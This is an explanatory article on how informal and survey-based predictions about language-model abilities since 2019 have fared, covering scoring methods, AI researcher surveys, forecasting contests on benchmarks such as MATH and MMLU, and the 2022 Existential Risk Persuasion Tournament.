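# How informal predictions about language models have fared since 2019

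## What an informal prediction is and how it can be scored

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, researchers, executives, bloggers and critics have repeatedly said in public what language models would soon do or would never do. An informal prediction is a dated public statement of this kind, made outside any fixed procedure for recording and scoring forecasts. Surveys, contests and forecasting panels do have such procedures, but they capture the expectations of much the same people, so it makes sense to read them alongside the informal predictions in essays and interviews.

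Most informal predictions are hard to score as stated. A scorable prediction needs a named ability, a date and a test clear enough that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the prediction came true. Forecasters call the decision about whether it came true the prediction's resolution.

One vague prediction was that the computer's power to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb Research, a consultancy that graded the old predictions of several science-fiction writers, marked it unambiguously right. The programmer Dan Luu, who went over Arb's grades in a 2022 review of futurists, would not have rated it, because no state of the world could make it false.

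By contrast, a 2022 tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments) in which year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The only point left to dispute is whether a gold-level score counts as winning a medal.

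### How the grader can decide the result

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. Kurzweil was still quoting that figure to Fortune (2017). Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, also used it in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support.

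Luu graded that Wikipedia list as it stood when Diamandis wrote. Of the 59 items clear enough to rate, 4 (7%) were right. Counting three arguable items as right makes the score 7 of 62, or 11%.

Grading explains only part of the gap between 86% and 7%, because the two scores cover different lists of predictions. Kurzweil counted only predictions for 2009. The Wikipedia list also includes predictions for 2019, and twenty-year forecasts are harder than ten-year ones. Luu overstates the overlap in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of an AI critic, by describing the 7% as the score on "the exact predictions" behind the 86%.

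Still, the lists overlap, and the scoring rules can decide whether a prediction on both lists counts as correct. Luu reads each prediction as written, so one that joins several things with "and" is correct only if all of them happened. One prediction was that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks it wrong because only the book-sized ones were in real use. Kurzweil marks a nearly identical item "essentially correct", citing the iPod nano and a wrist computer.

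Luu and Kurzweil also differ on lateness. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, whereas Kurzweil argues that the book gave its dates by decade, so something that arrives two or three years late should still count. Counting all 12 of the "essentially correct" items as misses only lowers Kurzweil's own score from 86% to 78%.

Much more depends on how a scorer interprets ordinary words like "common" or "used". Kurzweil counts his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carry phones in shirt pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. He defends his prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that he never said most people would have them, and that some military units did. Luu replies that pilots already wore such displays in 1999, so a few specialised users in 2009 can't make the forecast a success.

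Luu also leaves vague predictions out of the count. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. This was technically true, and a lenient grader would have counted it as correct, but Luu calls it undefined because the kind of calculation was never specified.

Luu's grades for Steve Yegge are a cleaner test of how much the scoring rules matter, because the predictions and the grader stay the same. Yegge, a programmer, published nine predictions about the software industry in 2004. Grading them as written, Luu gave 4.5 of 9, or 50%. With credit for being right about the direction, Luu puts the score between 7 and 8 of 9, or roughly 78% to 89%.

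Even the number of predictions in a book can vary between counts. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports a self-assessment in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whereas the 2010 essay gives 147. He rated 102 of the 108 (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

Adding graders helps less than one would hope. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy took the result to be 12% true, a figure that comes from pooling all the votes. Luu instead averaged the votes on each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 round to "true". Averaging is harsh, since a few dissenting votes can push a statement out of the top category, but pooling is also flawed because raters chose which statements to skip.

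Luu's strictness seems right for checking a boast, since someone who can count a phone in a pocket as a computer embedded in clothing will rarely be marked wrong. But it loses information. Kurzweil wrote that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marks the prediction wrong because the "and" requires both. Neural networks, the technique behind every language model, were in very wide use by then, and that part of the prediction is the more interesting one for a reader who cares about AI.

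The best protection is to settle the rules beforehand. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to be taken for a human in conversation, and the two men negotiated elaborate rules for the test. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win if a computer first passed the test in 2033, but says the prediction would still be "essentially correct".

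### Scoring probabilities and dates

The share of correct predictions is also a flawed measure because forecasters can raise it by making safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets, which Luu attributes to Caplan mostly taking the conservative side against people who have said something rash. Kurzweil's few correct predictions in Luu's count were also safe, such as that the world economy would not collapse.

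Probabilities partly solve this problem because they show how surprising the forecaster thought an event would be. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to the Olympiad result that came about in 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6%. Their scores on that question are

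(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84.

Both are very poor. A single question is weak evidence, however, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times.

The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 100% can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%.

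Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a blogger gives 80% to each of ten predictions and eight come true, the blogger is well calibrated on those ten. If only five come true, the blogger is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If half of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another forecaster says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. With AI questions in particular, one unexpectedly fast year can decide twenty of them together, so twenty misses may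 amount to a single mistake about the speed of progress.

Many predictions give a year or a quantity without a probability. The natural way to score these is by signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 he cited an IBM machine of that speed that was due to start work in 2012. If it started on schedule, the error is 2009 − 2012 = −3 years. If someone forecasts that a model will score 50% on a test and it scores 80%, the error is −30 percentage points.

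A negative error on a date means that the forecaster expected progress too early, but a negative error on a score means that the forecaster expected too little progress. Averages can also mislead, because errors of −30 and +30 average to zero, as if both forecasts had been exact.

### What language models became able to do, 2019 to 2026

Many of the sharper predictions refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. These come up most often:

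- MATH: 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a single answer to check.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Guessing gets 25%.
- FrontierMath: several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. The model has to write a change to the code that passes the project's tests.

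The evaluation group METR uses a different kind of measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The tasks are mostly software work. A one-hour horizon at 50% means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

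With those in hand, the outcomes run roughly as follows.

- February 2019: GPT-2 writes a coherent paragraph or two, then loses the thread.
- May 2020: GPT-3, over a hundred times larger, picks up simple tasks such as translation or short sums from a few examples in its prompt.
- 2021: OpenAI's Codex writes short pieces of working code from a description in English. When MATH comes out that spring, the best models solve about 7% of it.
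- June 2022: Google's Minerva solves about 50% of MATH.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the general public starts talking to language models.
- March 2023: GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam and scores about 86% on MMLU.
- September 2024: OpenAI's o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solves most of MATH.
- December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, with about 25% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified.
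- March 2025: METR's researchers introduce the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best model's 50% horizon is about an hour.
- July 2025: AI systems reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- November 2026: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

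### Two simple yardsticks

A forecaster's score means more when compared with the score of a simple rule that requires no judgment. One such rule, "nothing changes", uses today's value as the forecast for every future date. The other, trend extrapolation, extends the recent rate of change.

Predicting that nothing changes and predicting that the trend continues are both harder to beat than they sound. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than either. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "nothing changes" and none that it beat the trend. However, the questions also covered nuclear weapons, renewable energy and bioweapons. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that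 move slowly, and "nothing changes" is close to the right answer on such questions.

A forecast of "nothing changes" usually does poorly on AI. In March 2025, METR's time horizon was about one hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For November 2026, twenty months later, "nothing changes" gives one hour, while the trend gives 20 ÷ 7, or nearly three doublings, which comes to about seven hours. METR's figure is 27 hours, so the signed errors are −26 and −20 hours, and even the trend forecast was low by a factor of almost four. That factor is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the trend forecast still seems to have been too low, since Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

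## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors of machine-learning papers four times, using nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey took place almost three years before GPT-2, but most of its short-range forecasts were for dates after GPT-2's release.

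AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers the second round, which ran from June to August 2022 and drew 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third, held in October 2023. The researchers widened the pool to six conferences and journals, paid each respondent $50, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people they reached. A fourth round followed in 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another group's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, but that survey reworded many of the questions, so its answers aren't directly comparable with the others.

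### From answers to a single date

The questions that are easiest to score are about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. AI Impacts asked when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only a few tasks. Each task received between 24 and 52 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023.

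A random half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of success by each.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth rising curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives for success by year t, the combined forecast is the plain average over all n people:

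F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published median date is the year in which F(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of success by 2030 at 10%, 40% and 100%. The average is 50%, so the median date is 2030, although only one of the three thought success by then was more likely than not.

### The language and mathematics milestones

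Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Levermore used only answers from respondents who had named years, and their medians often differ from the combined dates that Grace and colleagues published. The table gives both. The error is the combined 2016 date minus the year of achievement, so a positive number means that AI achieved the task sooner than the researchers expected.

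| Task | 2016 survey, combined | 2016 survey, those who named years | 2023 survey | Achieved | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | by 2033 | by early 2023 | 0 or more |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2026 | by 2033 | by early 2023 | +1 or more |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | by 2033 | after February 2023 | +1 at most |
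| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2026 | by 2033 | 2021 | +3 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | 2023 | by 2033 | 2023 (disputed) | +3 |
| Answer open-ended googleable questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | by 2033 | by early 2023 | +3 or more |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | by 2033 | by early 2023 | +3 or more |
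| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | by 2033 | by 2026 | +24 or more |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2045 | 2026 (disputed) | +33 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 | +24 (2023 survey) |

"By 2033" is vague because Grace and colleagues plot most of the later medians on a chart and print figures only for tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. They print no list for 2022, but the 2022 dates for the 32 tasks were on average one year later than the 2023 dates. The 2023 questionnaire kept all the old tasks, including ones that AI had arguably already achieved. The errors may also be up to a year too small, because respondents were forecasting when a lab could have done the task with a year's work.

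The clearest dispute is over the essay. Levermore marked it as not achieved by February 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, only "a 5 - maybe a 6". Levermore replied that GPT-4 probably did meet the standard, and that it would be reasonable to count it because the model already existed in February. Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, counted the essay as achieved and noted that GPT-4 does well even in college classes. Their judgments put the date at March 2023 at the latest, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

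The 2016 respondents who named years gave a median of seven years for the essay, which correctly put it in 2023. The combined date for all respondents was 2026, three years late.

The evidence that the coding milestone was met is weaker than it looks. In the survey's description, the system must write the program from only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. OpenAI's Codex worked from a description in English and had almost certainly seen sorting programs in its training data. Levermore counts the task as achieved anyway, and by 2023 few people would have disagreed.

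The errors in mathematics are far larger. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 and solved long-standing open problems in 2026, so 2026 is a cautious date for the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The theorem milestone is harder to judge because it requires a system to routinely choose its own theorems, and a strict grader could consider it unmet. But even if AI only reaches it in 2030, the date forecast in the 2016 survey will have been 29 years too late.

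GPT-4 did little to change these expectations. Among respondents who named years, the average answer about theorems changed by less than a tenth of a year between 2022 and 2023, though with a margin of error of about seven years.

### Language early, games and robots late

Across all 32 tasks, the 2016 respondents' forecasts look quite good. Levermore estimates that they expected AI to have achieved about 9 of the tasks by early 2023, and counts 10 that it had. Lengthening all their predicted waiting times by half, or cutting them by a third, would have made their Brier score worse.

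The researchers' total was about right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI progressed faster than they expected in text and code, but slower in games and robotics. They had forecast 2019 for AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, and 2022 for it to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant and to beat the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen. Levermore found that AI had done none of these by February 2023.

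The Brier score also suggests that the researchers were better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. Levermore calculates a score of 0.21 in one version of the analysis and 0.19 in another. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21. Levermore takes a more favourable view, because randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. But that test is easy to pass, because shuffling confident forecasts makes many of them badly wrong. The comparison with a uniform 31% forecast is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since nobody in 2016 knew that the total would be 10, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down slightly worsens their score.

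### Why the 2022 answers fared worse

The second survey closed in August 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to Cotra, the respondents had expected the school essay and the open-ended questions to take years, but the two models could do both within months. The combined forecast for the essay in 2016 was nearly ten years, and it took about seven. In the summer of 2022, even a three-year forecast would have been several times too long.

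One reason is that the researchers had hardly changed their minds since 2016. GPT-3 and Codex both appeared between the two surveys, yet the median date for machines outperforming people at everything moved by only one year. The form of the questions probably also made the forecasts less accurate. Half the respondents had to give probabilities for dates at least ten years away, so they could not say that they expected something within a year.

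Researchers may also have had less faith in the methods behind these models than their reputation suggested. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, in May and June 2022. Respondents gave their own views on disputed questions and then guessed how their colleagues would answer. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) could solve the field's practical problems. They also overestimated how many thought benchmarks were useful, and underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure, such as grammar, still mattered.

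The respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language at all. None of these opinions includes a date, so nobody can score them as forecasts. They do show that researchers who rely on hearsay can badly misjudge what their own field believes. A researcher who doubted scaling in mid-2022, for example, probably underestimated how many others shared that doubt.

### Machines that outperform people at everything

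AI Impacts also asked about a much more distant event, and asked about it in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases respondents were to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues give these combined dates:

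| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts headlined the 2024 round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. However, the date for a 10% chance was later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey.

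The two 50% dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not tasks, or may think about adoption despite the instructions. Respondents to the occupation question had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem further off.

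Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question greatly affects the forecasts. In 2023, the combined forecast put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away when respondents named years, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same gap in the raw answers. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when others were asked for the chance within 20 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the wording must have caused most of the difference.

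The method of combining the answers also matters. Adamczewski merged the task and occupation results and used the median respondent instead of the average, which gave a 50% date of 2073 from the same survey that produced the widely reported 2047. Respondents also disagreed widely. The middle half gave full automation by 2048 between a 1% and a 60% chance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

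People with a settled view of when such machines will arrive would give roughly the same answer to both versions of the question. Most respondents probably had no such view and worked out an answer on the spot, using the numbers in the question as a guide. A single date like 2047 therefore deserves little weight. The change between surveys is more informative because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. Even the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, whose forecast was the later of the two, expected these machines in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

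### Untrained forecasters in a hurry

One objection to all these surveys is that the respondents are not trained forecasters and gave the questions little time. The whole questionnaire took about 12 minutes in 2016 and a median of 16 minutes in 2023. In the introduction to the 2022 version, AI Impacts asked only for "current best guesses". For comparison, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

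Haste could well explain why the wording mattered so much, but it explains the errors on specific tasks less well. Hurried guesses should miss in both directions on every kind of task, but these researchers mostly underestimated progress on language and mathematics and overestimated it on games and robots. That looks more like a shared misjudgment about which problems were hard. People with good forecasting records made it too. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a lower probability than the subject experts did.

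The results may also depend on who replied. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond in 2023, and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. By then companies were building the leading language models, so the survey probably underrepresented the people closest to those models. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this or other differences in response rates had much effect on the results.

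Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents, and they cite the wording effects and the wide disagreement as signs of inaccuracy. They argue that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that researchers know the technology and how fast it has moved. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that policymakers act on some guess about the future whether they admit it or not, and that many informed guesses are often better than the decision-maker's unspoken one. She would treat the results as "rough estimates".

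The point about averaging is only half convincing. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everybody shares, and on mathematics the shared error was decades. Grace's point about policy is stronger, at least where no better method exists. For abilities that a benchmark tracks, forecasters can extend the trend, and Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Nobody had a trend line for school essays, but the researchers' 2016 guess about them was only about three years off.

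## Contests and panels that asked for numbers

AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do loosely described tasks. Since 2021, other groups have asked for narrower predictions, such as the best score on a specific benchmark by a specific date, usually with a range around it. Some have paid forecasters for accuracy. Narrower questions leave less room to argue about whether a prediction was right, and they make it possible to measure how far off it was.

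### Steinhardt's contests, from 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, commissioned the first contest in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 involves recognising what happens in a video, and a version of CIFAR-10 involves classifying small images altered to fool the model.

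Between 60 and 70 people took part. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, or about $20 per question for the average participant.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

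The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in under a year, but it rose sevenfold. They also gave probability distributions, and the results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% ranges. Well-calibrated forecasters who gave four such ranges would have at least one miss less than half the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters considered even a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

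Steinhardt had expected even less progress. In 2021 he called the forecasters' figure of 52% for June 2025 "wild", but Google's Minerva came within two points of it three years early.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because Google happened to publish Minerva on the day of the deadline. The record before Minerva was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. But Minerva's score would then have far exceeded the forecast for the following year, which was 21%.

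Low pay and a clumsy website may also have contributed. Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some ranges were narrower than the forecasters wanted. But better pay and software evidently didn't solve the problem. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no limit on its width, and it still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by 2026.

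In July 2022 Steinhardt also forecast MATH scores, and *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning from a one-hour session with the research group. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would take them from 50.3% to 85.1%. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a big jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gives 71%.

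The group also listed possible improvements, such as a better way to choose among a model's many attempts at a problem. They added up the likely effects and got 71% again. Steinhardt then raised the forecast to 73%, closer to the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions.

| Benchmark | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Hypermind | Actual score, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
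| MATH | 73% | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | similar | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The Hypermind figures are from mid-July 2022, a month before that round closed. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that Metaculus had done best, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecasts. Hypermind came last because the MMLU result was again far outside its range.

Steinhardt's reasons held up fairly well. For MMLU, Steinhardt had named larger models as the main source of progress, and GPT-4 set the record without any special technique. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed most of the right improvements but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

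*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from the ranking that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Two benchmarks in one year are weak evidence for that. Steinhardt also had to rank some of the forecasters on predictions for 2024 before the outcomes were known, using Metaculus's newer forecast in place of the actual results.

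Steinhardt was also both a contestant and the judge, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". He disqualified a method that scored about ten points higher than the 69.6% result, and was described in the same paper, because it had been trained on data that the rules excluded. If he had allowed it, the MATH forecast would have been several points too low instead of slightly too high.

Even the best of these forecasts proved too low over a longer period. In July 2022, the Metaculus forecast for June 2025 was 88% on MATH, but OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95% by September 2024. The original Hypermind forecast of 52% for June 2025 was more than 40 points too low.

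### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally debated them with the other group in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts throughout. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers wanted to encourage both accuracy and persuasive reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so they did not rush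 their forecasts. Haste may have hurt the AI Impacts surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the eventual results on three language benchmarks. One of them, QuALITY, consists of questions about long passages of text.

| Benchmark | Experts' probability of the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
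|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts did better on all three, giving each result at least twice the probability the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three happening. That overstates how wrong the superforecasters were, because the same few models raised all three scores.

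Some of the difference probably came from who knew about recent results. In the opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva came out at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed it or run out of time. The AI experts seem to have known about it. By the end, their median for 2024 was 80%, and the superforecasters had raised theirs as well. In the discussion, one participant cited the Hypermind result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

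Discussion could also make a forecast worse. By the end, the experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, which a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence described as a massive underestimate. A commenter on the post found in the tournament's report that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecast after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs slightly.

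#### Accuracy across all the topics

When the Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

The experts' greater optimism about technology helps to explain this. It made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

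Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That is roughly the gap between the middle of a ranking and its bottom 3%. But individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that the trend would simply continue.

On a typical question, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the difference in accuracy between the groups. The three benchmarks above were exceptions because both groups erred in the same direction on them.

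The organisers had also hoped to learn whom to believe about the distant future. If the people who were right about 2024 held similar views on human extinction, that would be a reason to trust those views. The Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

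This does not settle the dispute about long-run risk. A person with any view about AI could do well on many of the 38 questions by expecting little to change. Questions that resolve in 2030 may better distinguish between people with different views. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, using his own definition. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

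### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, asked its readers around the turn of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, to analyse the 421 responses.

The RE-Bench benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means the model's solution performs as well as the code it started with, and 1 means it performs as well as a human expert's. Cybench draws its tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

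| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
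| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | +1.4 points |

The starting values for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include o3, which OpenAI announced after some people had already answered.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts made before o3, whose median was about 30% below the eventual result, with later ones, whose median was about 10% too high. The RE-Bench forecast was also close, but the final score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, which would make the forecast an underestimate.

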